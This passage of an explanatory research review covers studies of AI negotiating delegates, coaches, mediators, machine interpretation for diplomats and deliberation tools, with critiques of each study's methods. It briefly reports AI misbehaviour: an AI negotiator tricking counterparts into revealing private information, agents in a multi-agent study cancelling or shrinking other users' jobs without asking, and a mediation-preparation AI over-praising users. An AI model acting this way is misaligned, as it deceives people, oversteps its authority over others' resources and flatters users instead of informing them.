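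Most people who preferred the advisor liked its performance, and many also wanted to stay in control. Players who wanted no AI often said they didn't trust it, which was reasonable because the researchers had deliberately not told anyone that the AI was better at the game than people are. In a real negotiation, a user would also want to know what private information the delegate might reveal. MIT Sloan describes a contest between AI negotiators in which one of the agents that won the most for itself tried to trick its counterparts into revealing such information. A person would probably find the request suspicious, but an LLM trained to follow instructions might comply.

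### Showing people which offers might work

An alternative is to let people make their own offers and help them keep track of what the other side might accept. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai built a display for this and tested it with 32 people. Each played a tenant negotiating over one, three, five or seven issues with GPT-4 as the landlord.

For each issue, the software estimates how likely the landlord is to accept each of the seven options. Each starts at about 14%. When the landlord proposes an option, the software multiplies that option's probability by up to 0.8, its neighbours' by 0.4 and the others' by 0.1, then rescales them all to add up to 100%. If the landlord opens with option 4, its probability rises to 40%, options 3 and 5 get 20% each, and the rest get 5% each. If the landlord proposes option 4 again, it rises to 64%, its neighbours fall to 16% each and the rest to 1% each.

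The software also factors in how consistent the landlord's offers have been, and shades in green the options that seem both acceptable to the landlord and good enough for the tenant. One weakness is that an opening offer shows what a landlord would like, which may be very different from the least they would accept.

Without the display, tenants did about equally well with one issue and with three, but clearly worse with five and worse still with seven. With the display, their results didn't fall significantly as the number of issues grew. The combined payoff for tenant and landlord also rose, so the tenants weren't just taking points from the landlord.

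However, everyone completed the four negotiations without the display before the ones with it. The researchers argue that the reverse order would have spoiled the comparison because people couldn't forget what the display had taught them. But with this order, practice could explain the improvement, and even why it was larger with more issues, since a harder task leaves more to learn. A second group that negotiated twice without the display would have shown how much people improved through practice alone. The paper also contradicts itself about whether the display made negotiations shorter or longer. And because the landlord was software, half of the joint payoff didn't go to a person.

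### Does coaching lead to better deals?

Other tools coach people before or between negotiations. At an AI summit held by Harvard's Program on Negotiation, Michael Morris of Columbia University presented ACE, an LLM that practises with users and points out their mistakes. Its developers built a list of typical mistakes from transcripts of MBA students negotiating and from experts' advice. In an experiment, people who received ACE's feedback between two negotiations improved significantly more than those who got no feedback or a different kind. The published abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement or its effect on the other side.

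At the same event, Harang Ju of MIT described an experiment that could provide more useful evidence. An AI tool suggests messages in a warm or a dominant style to people as they negotiate, and the experiment measures the value of the deal and how fair it seems. The abstract reports no results.

*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) had 267 people prepare to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off. Some used an AI coach built on negotiation theory, some used ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest read a handbook containing the same theory. Participants found the handbook easier to use than either AI tool and felt more empowered by it. The study measured how prepared people felt, so it doesn't show which group would have got the best results. But it suggests that studies of AI coaching should compare it with written advice as well as with no help.

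### Did AI raise executives' joint gains by 84%?

*When AI Joins the Table* (Rana, 2025) reports that joint gains were 84.4% higher when both sides used LLMs than in negotiations without AI. The participants were 120 senior executives on business school courses, who negotiated the sale of a law library between two firms. They had two and a half hours of training in using LLMs for negotiation. Those with AI used it during an hour of preparation and could consult it again in a three-minute break during the 35-minute negotiation.

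This test is more realistic than a game with coloured chips because it used experienced negotiators and a case with several issues. But there doesn't seem to be a published paper behind the claim, only an entry in a data repository that summarises the results and describes the method. The summary gives percentages without the underlying scores or any margin of error. Each of the four conditions had only 15 negotiations, so a few unusually good or bad deals could change the averages a lot.

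If the law library case had a fixed maximum joint gain, an 84.4% rise would be possible only if the executives without AI had achieved at most 54% of it (1 divided by 1.844). At 54%, those with AI would have had to reach the maximum on average. Such a rise is possible, since people in the chip game also missed nearly half of the surplus. The case may also have allowed creative deals with no clear upper limit. But the delegate in the chip game, the most successful of the three tools, raised joint surplus by only about 16% in relative terms.

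Rana also has a commercial interest in the result. NegoAI's *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes (Even Without Trust)*, an episode of Rana's podcast, repeats the figures and promotes workflows that Rana developed for sales and purchasing teams. The claim may still be true, but it shouldn't carry much weight until the full data and analysis are available.

### When only one side has AI

Companies will often have better AI than the people they negotiate with. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) notes that Walmart already uses an automated system to negotiate with suppliers on a scale that human negotiators couldn't manage. If only one side has an AI, the other could end up worse off, even if the same AI raises joint surplus when both sides have it.

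Rana reports that buyers with AI got 48.2% better deals than the sellers they faced, and sellers with AI did 40.6% better than buyers. When both sides had AI, the gap was only 2.2%. These figures compare the two sides, so they don't show whether the side without AI lost anything.

The café and the carpenter show why. Without AI, they each gained £200. Suppose the café then gets an AI and gains 48.2% more than the carpenter. The carpenter could be worse or better off than before, depending on the joint surplus. If it is still £400, the café gets £239 and the carpenter £161, which is £39 less than before. But if the AI has also helped them find a deal worth £500 in total, the café gets £299 and the carpenter £201, slightly more than before.

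The same question applies to an older coaching tool from 2019 that suggested tactics to sellers as they bargained. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) reports that the tool raised profits by nearly 60%. If price is the only thing to negotiate, any extra profit for the seller comes from the buyer.

In some experiments, people negotiate directly against an AI. For *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had pairs of players divide 100 points. If they didn't agree in the first round, one player's points fell to 60% of their value and the other's to 40%. An even split would then be worth 30 points to one player and 20 to the other, instead of 50 each, so half of the total value would be lost.

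People made less generous offers to the AI than to other people. They accepted unfair offers from the AI about as readily as from a person, but became more willing to accept such offers when the AI's earnings might go to another participant. They also reached agreement sooner, which preserved joint surplus, though probably partly because they settled for less. A company might gain by reminding people that its AI always bargains for somebody's benefit.

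AI negotiators don't always do better than human ones. Fu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026) in which people playing retailers negotiated with LLM suppliers over price and quantity. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between two people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers rather than talk freely, the AI suppliers obtained higher prices and a larger share of the surplus. So the effect of facing a stronger negotiator seems to depend partly on the rules of the negotiation.

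### One AI each, or one for everyone?

If everyone has an AI delegate, the delegates will end up dealing with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate AI agent with having a single coordinator agent act for all of them. The users were simulated, so the study shows how well the agents served the requests they received, but not how real people would have reacted.

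In each of four settings, users had to share something limited. These are the results for three of them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, when the separate agents could message one another:

| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
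| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, a group ordered food or booked a trip together, and one user had a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

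Often the agents passed the request on, but the agent placing the order acted before reading it. That agent had been sent the request in at least 94% of cases but had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model. The researchers reran failed cases with a simple rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule.

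When four agents shared a computing budget, 66% of those running on Claude Sonnet 5 took any action during the run, compared with only 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on models from OpenAI and Alibaba cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking about four to seven times per run.

These results are compatible with those from the chip game, because the two studies make different comparisons. Zhu and colleagues asked whether people do better with AI than without it, while *Worse Together* has no groups of people without AI. The rules also differ. In the chip game, a trade goes through only if another player accepts it, while in the group order, one agent could commit everybody. An AI delegate is probably safer where each person or their agent has to consent before anything becomes final.

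The study also doesn't show that people with conflicting interests should share a single AI. The coordinator knew what everyone wanted and decided for them instead of negotiating. The researchers also set the value of each job or request, which real users might dispute. And better instructions sometimes made a coordinator unnecessary. When the researchers told the clinic's separate agents to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on information from relatives, their success rate rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

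### Can an AI mediate a quarrel?

A dispute is harder to settle than a sale because the parties are arguing about a wrong that one of them has suffered, or thinks they have. Anger can win concessions in an ordinary negotiation, but in a dispute it tends to provoke more anger. An AI mediator therefore has to calm people down as well as find a deal.

The simplest way to test an AI mediator is to ask people whether its messages look good. In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) gave 50 invented disputes to people and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each dispute, both had to choose a type of intervention and write a message to the parties. Losey's *Can AI Replace Human Mediators?* reports that judges preferred the AI's choice of intervention in 22 cases and the human's in 19, with 9 ties. The AI did much better at writing messages, where judges preferred its version in 60% of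 cases and rated the two equally in another 24%.

The judges were the researchers themselves, though they didn't know who had written each message. The human writers weren't mediators, and none was a native English speaker, which put them at a disadvantage in a test of clear English prose. Most importantly, nobody was actually in dispute, so the test couldn't show whether any of the messages would help people settle.

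*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, uses a more heated scenario. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller has refused a refund and thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They argue over the refund, the reviews and who should apologize.

In the first of two studies, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 read old transcripts of people role-playing this dispute and say when it would step in. On average, it rated the need to intervene at 5.5 out of 10 in disputes that later ended without agreement and 3.2 in those that were resolved. Of 106 people who compared its interventions with those of untrained humans, 71 preferred the AI's. This comparison again measures only how outsiders judge the messages.

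In the second study, human mediators with no special training joined 98 live role-played disputes. The parties reached agreement in 81% of disputes where the mediator spoke and 77% of those where the mediator stayed silent. The difference was not significant, but mediators stayed silent in only about 17 disputes. They may also have been more likely to speak when a dispute was going badly, which would hide any benefit.

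Hale and colleagues then asked an LLM when it would have intervened in the same disputes. In the half where the human's timing was closest to the LLM's, 11% ended without agreement, compared with 29% in the other half. The researchers take this as a sign that LLMs could mediate well.

But the match may simply reflect how easy the dispute was. In a calm dispute, the human and the LLM are both likely to stay silent, so their timing matches perfectly, and the dispute is also likely to end in agreement. A second measure partly avoids this problem because it covers only disputes where the mediator spoke, and tests whether the LLM would have intervened for the same reason. Closer matches again went with fewer failures, and this result was statistically significant. But no AI took part in any of the conversations, so neither measure shows what would have happened if one had.

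### An AI mediator in a live dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) took that step with the same jersey dispute. They recruited 164 people to play the seller and assigned them to an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator. After each message, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. When the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to both parties. Human mediators worked from the same instructions and could also speak after any message.

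Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each issue mattered to them. The average seller put 39 points on avoiding a refund and 30 on getting the buyer's bad review removed. The buyer had 57 points on getting a refund and 14 on keeping the review. These different priorities leave room for trades like the one between the café and the carpenter.

If the seller refuses a refund and the buyer keeps the review, the seller scores 39 and the buyer 14, a total of 53. If the seller gives a full refund and the buyer removes the review, the seller scores 30 and the buyer 57, a total of 87. The second outcome is worse for the seller, so a good mediator would look for something to add. An apology from the buyer was worth another 15 points to the average seller, which would raise the seller's score to 45 and leave both sides better off than in the first outcome.

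The AI suggested trade-offs significantly more often than the human mediators did and was significantly better at reducing negative emotion. It may also have helped the parties find better deals when their priorities differed more, but this result was only marginally significant.

The researchers measured the room for trade by comparing the two sides' lists of priorities:

room for trade = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

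The result is 0 if the two sides divide their points in the same way and 1 if they care about entirely different things. A seller with average priorities would score only about 0.08 against this buyer. Individual sellers' priorities varied a lot, so the two sides differed more in some disputes. But if the AI's advantage depends on differing priorities, it may be small in a typical refund dispute, where both sides care most about the money.

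The experiment also made the mediator's job easier than usual by showing both human and AI mediators how each side had divided its points. In a real dispute, the parties may hide their priorities or not know them. Even in this experiment, people's priorities after the dispute correlated only moderately with their earlier ones (0.58).

The largest limitation is that the buyer was always an AI, GPT-4o. The researchers used an AI buyer to make sure the disputes needed mediation, because many buyers in earlier versions never got angry. The study can therefore show whether an AI mediator calms a human seller, but not whether it can get two angry people to settle.

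This study is also in tension with *Robots in the Middle*, whose judges marked down human messages that proposed very specific solutions because they thought a mediator shouldn't impose one. Yet proposing specific trades may be how an AI mediator raises joint surplus. Outside judges could easily prefer polite, neutral messages that do little to settle a dispute, so their ratings are a poor substitute for measuring its outcome.

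### Preparing people for mediation

Mediators often talk to each party separately before a joint session to find out what matters to them and what they might give up, but many skip this step. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no substantive conversations before the first session in civil cases, and 61% had none in family cases. An AI could hold these early conversations without replacing the mediator.

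Bergen and Kraus asked 38 students to prepare for an argument with two invented roommates about chores, guests and noise. Twenty talked to an AI for eight to ten minutes, and the rest talked to a professional mediator. Few other studies compare an AI with professionals. The AI system used GPT-4o in four roles: estimating the person's priorities and mood, holding the conversation, checking each message before sending it, and writing a summary for the human mediator.

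Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI also estimated people's preferences more accurately than the professional mediators did. But about 37% of its messages affirmed what the person had said, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages, and some participants complained that it was "too positive".

This praise may have made compromise harder. On a five-point scale, people rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important after talking to the AI, but 0.36 points less important after talking to a human mediator. Someone who leaves a preparation session more attached to their demands could be harder to reach a deal with, even if they feel more confident. However, the groups were small and the two kinds of mediator differed in many other ways, so the praise may not have caused the change.

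The researchers then told the AI to praise less, challenge vague answers and ask what the roommates might think. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 17%, slightly below the human rate. The students' confidence in negotiating rose significantly, which it hadn't with the first version, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The second study reports no change in how important the students found the issues, so it is unclear whether the new instructions made anyone more flexible.

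No participant in either study went on to negotiate. Students who felt well prepared might have reached better agreements with their roommates, or just argued their own case with more conviction.

### From role play to real cases

None of these mediation studies measured whether an AI helped settle a real dispute. *Robots in the Middle* and the first study by Hale and colleagues collected ratings of messages. Their second study and the trial by Hale and Gratch recorded whether people reached a settlement, but in a role play where walking away meant losing a bonus. Someone who has actually been sold the wrong jersey may prefer losing money to apologizing, and a tenant facing eviction has far more at stake.

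Disputes over small online purchases are probably the best place to start using AI. Lawrence Kolin, a professional mediator whom Losey consulted, thinks AI could handle small cases efficiently but is less sure about disputes over a death, defamation or a large construction project. He argues that human mediators' ability to sense how people are feeling and build trust matters more in those cases. Mistakes also do less harm when the stakes are low, provided that people can easily refuse the AI's proposal and take their case to a human.

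At the Harvard summit, Amy Schmitz of Ohio State University described JusticeTech, a project working on harder cases. It is developing online dispute tools that use AI for people without lawyers. It focuses on evictions and on children missing school, and has nearly $1.6 million in grants for the eviction work. The summary describes the project's aims and research plans, but not the results of any cases.

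A court could learn a lot by offering an AI mediator on randomly chosen days and comparing those days' cases with cases from other days. It would need to record the terms of each settlement as well as how many cases settle. If the mediator helped more tenants and landlords to settle, but only because tenants agreed to leave sooner, the settlement rate alone would make it look successful.

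## Does AI translation help diplomats reach agreement?

Negotiators from different countries often have trouble understanding what the other side has said, which is a more basic problem than finding a good trade. AI translation could help, but only if it is accurate, the two sides understand each other better as a result, and that understanding leads to a better or faster agreement.

Researchers have mostly tested how well AI translates. No published study seems to have measured whether diplomats who use AI translation reach more agreements, or better ones. It could plausibly help, because a misunderstanding can prevent a deal that would suit both sides. But even perfect translation might not be enough, since two governments can understand each other well and still want incompatible things. The evidence so far is more encouraging for written documents than for interpretation (the live translation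 of speech).

### How an AI interprets a speech

*Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* (Ioannidis, 2026) describes two designs for AI speech translation. The more common one uses speech recognition to turn the speaker's words into text, machine translation to put the text into another language, and a synthetic voice to read out the result.

Each step can add errors, and later steps usually can't repair earlier ones. If the speech recognition hears "Haiti" as "Heidy", the translation step receives a woman's name and has little reason to turn it back into a country. Suppose each step handles 95% of sentences correctly, and errors at one step are independent of errors at the others. Then the share of sentences that come through all three correctly is

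0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

For a statement of ten sentences, the chance of no errors at all is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

The newer design is a single model that translates speech directly into the other language. This removes the written transcript, where a misheard name would carry over into the translation. It could also preserve what a transcript loses, such as a sarcastic tone. But without a transcript, it may be harder to check afterwards what went wrong.

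With both designs, a system that waits for more words can translate more accurately, because the end of a sentence can change the meaning of its beginning, but it falls further behind the speaker. When the World Health Organization (WHO) tested a commercial three-step system, the delay sometimes exceeded 32 seconds, compared with about 5 seconds for a human interpreter. In 32 seconds, someone speaking at 150 words a minute says 80 words. If a chair asks for objections to a decision and hears none for ten seconds, the chair could adopt it before some delegates have heard the question.

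### Is it good enough for a formal meeting?

In January 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, tested AI interpretation at a meeting about its use of languages. According to the ITU's *Summary Record of the Seventeenth Meeting* (2026), some delegates noticed improvements and welcomed more tests, but they cautioned, and ITU staff agreed, that the quality wasn't good enough for formal meetings or technical terms.

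The record contains opinions rather than scores, so it doesn't show how far the system fell short. Before the trial, the ITU's *Implementation of Resolution 154 (Rev. Bucharest, 2022) and Resolution 1372* (2025) had similarly judged AI interpretation inadequate for meetings with "negotiations and nuanced content". It also scheduled tests of an in-house system for mid-2026. These systems change quickly, so the January verdict may already be out of date.

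WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* gives the most detailed scores, from the 2025 test that had the long delays. WHO departments had asked WHO's interpreters whether AI could keep meetings multilingual when money was short. The interpreters chose 18 speeches from the World Health Assembly of May 2024, three in each of WHO's six official languages, and had a product called Wordly interpret each speech into the other five languages, for a total of 90 interpretations.

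Graders divided each interpretation into segments of one or two sentences and scored the content of each segment 1, 0.5 or 0. The average score was 46%, and only one interpretation, from English into French, reached the pass mark of 75%. Scores were low partly because the software had trouble recognizing which language was being spoken. But even when the testers specified the language in advance, the average was only 48%, compared with 40% when the software had to detect it.

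The graders also looked for errors that could embarrass or offend someone, and found between one and nine in every interpretation. When Spain's delegate referred to terrorist attacks by Hamas, the spoken Arabic replaced "Hamas" with a meaningless word, "Ifer", and the written transcript replaced it with the United States. In another speech, a fall in maternal deaths "by about 70%" became a fall "to about 70%" in French and Russian, which would turn a drop from 100 deaths to 30 into a drop from 100 to 70.

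The mistake about maternal deaths may be the more dangerous kind in a negotiation because "to about 70%" sounds reasonable, while a listener who hears "Ifer" knows that something has gone wrong and can ask.

The test was hard because the interpreters chose speeches with difficult features, such as strong accents, acronyms and names. Half of the speeches were very fast, and 14 of the 18 contained figures. The results cover only one vendor, and most of the graders worked for WHO's language service, which has an interest in AI not replacing its staff. Two current or former interpreting teachers from the University of Geneva helped with the grading.

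More importantly, nobody graded human interpreters on the same speeches. A professional who had to leave out parts of a very fast speech would lose marks too, so we can't tell from the 46% how much worse the AI was than a person. Errors such as naming the wrong party as a perpetrator of terrorism are still hard to dismiss, whoever did the grading.

The report concluded that AI interpretation was unfit for meetings with outsiders, but WHO's current rules are slightly more permissive. WHO's staff guidance page *External facing* (2026) allows supervised AI interpretation in such meetings, only with tools that the language service has tested and approved. It also explains that supervision is limited because nobody has time to review a sentence of simultaneous interpretation before the audience hears it.

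For many meetings, however, the realistic alternative to AI is no interpretation. ITU's *Report on the Challenges and Opportunities of the Use of AI-Powered Interpretation* (2025) puts the cost of testing AI interpretation at roughly $150 to $300 an hour for all languages together, and recommends it mainly for informal meetings that have no budget for interpreters. In earlier trials, delegates found it acceptable for conveying general information in most languages, but not in Arabic. A UN-wide plan sets a target of using AI interpretation in at least 10% of meetings, subject to governments' approval or where there would otherwise be no interpretation.

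A delegate who speaks little English might well prefer an interpretation that is half right to none, but might be worse off if the errors sound plausible and they act on them. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some delegates AI interpretation and others none, then asking everyone what each speaker had proposed. That would test the second step, understanding, which the WHO and ITU trials didn't measure.

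### How does AI compare with professionals?

*Are AI translators ready to replace humans?*, an August 2026 news report in The Star, describes how the researchers Gao Fei and Wang Binhua compared chatbot translations of Chinese speeches at the UN with the official English versions. Although the researchers told the chatbots who was speaking, when, and against what political background, the AI versions were blander than the official ones, and their generic wording obscured ideas such as responsibility and obligation.

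This could matter a great deal in a negotiation. In a treaty, "shall" usually creates a duty and "should" usually doesn't. If an AI makes one side's demand sound like a suggestion, the other side may accept it, and the two will have agreed to different things. The news report gives no figures, so it is unclear how often the chatbots weakened an obligation. A translation can also differ from the official English version without being wrong.

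Ioannidis found that AI translation had a similar weakness in tone but made fewer errors overall than human interpreters. He compared the official Greek interpretation of three European Parliament speeches from November 2025 with translations by DeepL, a commercial machine translation system. He counted 49 errors in the human interpretation, 31 of them omissions, and 28 in DeepL's translations, none of them omissions. Excluding omissions, DeepL made more errors, 28 against 18. Eleven of DeepL's errors concerned tone or manner, a category in which he recorded no human errors.

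In one speech, a member of the Parliament said she wished she could thank the Council, which represents EU governments, and then thanked the European Commission for being there. The human interpreter added "at least" to the thanks, which made the criticism of the Council clearer, while the AI translated the sentence literally. Ioannidis considers the human version better, but that is debatable in a tense negotiation, where an interpreter who sharpens a complaint could provoke an argument that the speaker wanted to avoid. Ioannidis counted such changes as deliberate strategy, which helps explain why the human had no errors of tone.

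The AI also had a much easier job than the interpreter. DeepL worked from automatic transcripts of the finished speeches, while the interpreter had to keep up with people as they spoke. Ioannidis calls this a best case for the translation step. He was also the only person who marked the errors. The result suggests that AI can translate a finished political speech fairly completely, but not that it could do so live.

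A live experiment produced a very different ranking. In June 2025, Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, had two EU-accredited interpreters, two students and two commercial AI systems interpret the same event at the University of Warsaw. It included a talk in English about Japan and questions in Polish. These are the errors in three samples, which contained 2,073 words in total:

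| Who interpreted | Errors | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| EU-accredited interpreters | 11 | 5 |
| Students | 27 | 13 |
| AI system 1 | 53 | 26 |
| AI system 2 | 51 | 25 |

The AI's errors were also more likely to change the meaning. In a summary of a story, a family takes a Japanese woman's child to America, and she kills herself. One system said that the family "receive the Japanese" and that "he commits suicide". The other read a punctuation mark aloud as "dot", which suggests that it was also passing written text from one step to the next. So we probably can't learn much from the experiment about models that translate speech directly.

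The error rates from Warsaw and the European Parliament aren't comparable, because the researchers used different speeches and defined errors differently. Professional interpreters made about 5 errors per 1,000 words in one study and 23 in the other. But within each study, the conditions help explain whether the AI or the interpreters did better. The AI did well on completeness when it had the whole text and no deadline, and badly when it had to listen and speak at the same time.

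Neither study tested whether listeners with opposing interests understood one another. Researchers could adapt the bargaining experiments from the previous section to test this. Pairs who share no language could negotiate over several issues through an AI, a professional interpreter, or whatever English they have. Each person would then write down the terms privately. Researchers could see how good the deal was and whether both people thought they had made the same one.

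### More sales on eBay

The clearest evidence that machine translation leads to more deals comes from online shopping. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu studied eBay, which introduced its own translation system for customers in Spanish-speaking Latin America in 2014.

Sales could have risen anyway, so the economists compared the change in US sellers' exports to those countries with the change in exports to other countries over the same period. They estimated that the new system increased exports by 10.9%. The effect was larger for listings with longer titles and for less experienced buyers. This is consistent with translation causing the increase, because clearer text would help more in both cases.

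Unlike the studies of interpreters, this one links translation to completed transactions. But buyers and sellers on eBay already want to trade, and the listing usually describes most of what the deal involves. Once buyers understand what an item is, little else may prevent a sale. If they don't like it, they can buy from somebody else, and at worst a bad translation leads to a refund.

Governments negotiating a treaty usually can't switch to another counterpart, and they often struggle to agree because they want different things. They also tend to have interpreters for their most important talks, so AI translation would help them less than it helped eBay shoppers who struggled with English listings. The eBay result is probably a better guide to small practical arrangements, such as two border officials agreeing when to open a crossing, than to a peace treaty. It may also apply to informal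 conversations between diplomats, who often have no interpreter then and can correct mistakes more easily.

### When diplomats want to be vague

Diplomats sometimes choose words because each side can read them differently, so a clear translation may not be a good one. A well-known example is UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted in 1967 after the Six-Day War. The English text calls for Israel's forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel has argued that this doesn't require a complete withdrawal, because the text doesn't say "the territories" or "all territories". The French text says "des territoires occupés", which can mean "from the occupied territories", and Arab governments have relied on that reading.

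Ambiguity like this can be useful. The Libyan parties who settled on "Libya is one" knew that they still disagreed about federalism, and the phrase let them postpone that question and agree on other things first. Mistranslation can produce a similar text, but then neither side knows there is a disagreement to come back to, and they may not have reached an agreement at all.

If an AI translator picks the most likely meaning of a phrase that the negotiators deliberately left open, the translation will favour one side. It can also make a precise commitment vague, as the chatbots sometimes seem to have done with the Chinese speeches. Human translators face the same difficulty, but they can ask the drafters whether the vagueness is intentional, and an AI could be designed to do the same.

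Mistakes in written agreements can last much longer than mistakes in speech. A delegate who mishears a speech can still catch the problem when reading the draft, but an error that survives until the signing can become part of the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, when a treaty has official texts in several languages, each counts equally unless the parties decide otherwise. The convention also presumes that the terms mean the same in every version.

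AI might help catch such problems before a signing by comparing the language versions and listing phrases that are ambiguous in one and definite in another. Lawyers could then check whether each difference was deliberate. This might make some deals harder to close, because the list would draw attention to differences that both sides had tolerated. There seems to be no published test of how well AI preserves or detects deliberate ambiguity. A test would be fairly easy to run, since many adopted resolutions contain well-known disputed phrases.

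### Help for small delegations

Much of a diplomat's work is reading, and AI may help countries with few staff do it. *Diplomacy in the AI Era* (Foloppe, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on interviews with diplomats in Geneva, defines a small delegation as a mission to the UN there with five or fewer diplomats. Each diplomat may cover several subjects without deep knowledge of any. They can't attend every meeting or read every document, and draft resolutions don't always come in a language they read well.

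The ITU handles around 500 requests a month for machine-translated documents, with peaks during major events. Delegates said the translations were very helpful in preparing for meetings, but they had also found important errors, including in Chinese and in Russian abbreviations. Delegates have time to query an odd sentence when they are reading a draft the night before a meeting, but not when they are listening to live interpretation.

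The UN has also built a chatbot that answers questions about its official documents, meeting records and votes. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Digital & Technology Network (DTN) 29* (2025) says it can summarize what governments have said, cite the documents, and indicate when it can't find an answer. A diplomat with access could use it to check how another country voted on similar resolutions over the past decade. It was built for the UN staff who run conferences, and the UN was considering whether to open it to member states.

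Foloppe concludes that AI could help small delegations take part more effectively, but could also widen the gap between small and large delegations, because large ones can afford better tools and more training. Interviews can't show which effect is stronger. A shared UN tool would narrow the gap in access, but large delegations would still have more people to act on the results.

Someone also has to check AI translations. In November 2026, the UN secretary-general's spokesperson said that the organization uses AI for analysis and translation "always with a human in the loop". In the opinion piece *Artificial Intelligence at UN*, Abdellaoui (2026) objects that the UN's language services are leaving posts empty and expecting the remaining staff to handle more work. If that is right, a human may still approve each translation but have less time to catch errors, such as "to" in place of "by".

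Harvard's Belfer Center has a more ambitious project, MOVE 37, which aims to build AI tools for diplomats at every stage of a negotiation, from background research to the talks themselves. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) covers a February 2026 session in India where the team presented the project. The planned tools include a display that tracks countries' positions and a "sandbox" for trying out strategies.

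When 193 countries negotiated UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, the organization had to deal with 55,000 comments. Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, said AI could have mapped where each country stood and what it had traditionally argued for. The Yemen study described earlier gives some reason for optimism about this, because its software was more convincing at finding what each party had said than at measuring how far apart the parties were.

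However, Charlie Posniak, a researcher on the project, pointed out that negotiators sometimes misrepresent their positions on purpose, and that positions change during talks. If a country calls a clause unacceptable to win something in return for accepting it, a tool that relies on that statement will mark a possible deal as impossible. Posniak also said that success is hard to define when many parties want different things.

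The session presented plans and prototypes but no evidence that they help diplomats negotiate better. The team intends to develop ways of evaluating its tools, and role-played negotiations with assigned priorities would be a sensible start. The team would need to test the tools both when every delegation uses them and when only the largest ones do, because a position tracker might help everyone find a compromise, or it might mainly help a well-staffed delegation work out the smallest concession the others would accept.

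## Do the gains last and carry over to real decisions?

A treaty may have to hold for decades, but researchers who test AI tools usually record their main result within minutes. In most of the trials, little depended on that result:

| Experiment | When the researchers took the main result | What was at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues: group statements | Within a round of about 15 minutes | No real decision |
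| Alsobay and colleagues: choosing a city | At the end of a ten-minute discussion | An invented decision, with no bonus for a right answer |
| Córdova and colleagues: choosing a professor | When the group voted | An invented decision, with $1.50 each for a correct unanimous vote |
| Parisi and colleagues: dividing a donation | After each five-minute discussion | Real donations, $7,200 in total |
| Zhu and colleagues: trading chips | During the game | Gains in the game |
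| Hale and Gratch: the jersey dispute | At the end of the role play | A bonus, which people lost if they walked away |

People who endorse a statement may change their minds days later, and results taken this early can't show whether they do. There seems to be no published survey that returned to the Habermas Machine's groups weeks later. Tessler, Evans and colleagues leave open whether people need to trust one another to accept a proposal in the long term. The virtual citizens' assembly met weekly for three weeks, so a future one could easily include a follow-up by asking people in the last week about an issue they had discussed in the first.

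Some tools have been used repeatedly for years. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, describe a Stanford University platform they helped develop. It runs spoken discussions for groups of roughly 8 to 15 people without a human moderator. The software manages the speaker queue and privately nudges quiet members, sometimes suggesting an argument the group has barely discussed. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, and 54 of its deliberations had at least 100 participants.

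Gelauff and colleagues also summarize a trial in Finland that randomly assigned people to meet in person or on an ordinary video call, both with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal, where people used audio only, found much the same. So automated moderation seems to work in quite different countries. But people use the platform to exchange views, not to reach agreement, and a group can remain as divided as before even if its average opinion shifts.

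### What lasts after one person talks to an AI

The best evidence of lasting change comes from one-on-one conversations with an AI. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then spent three rounds, or about eight minutes, arguing against the theory. A control group talked to the AI about something else.

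In the first of two studies, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant rebound. About 14% of people didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

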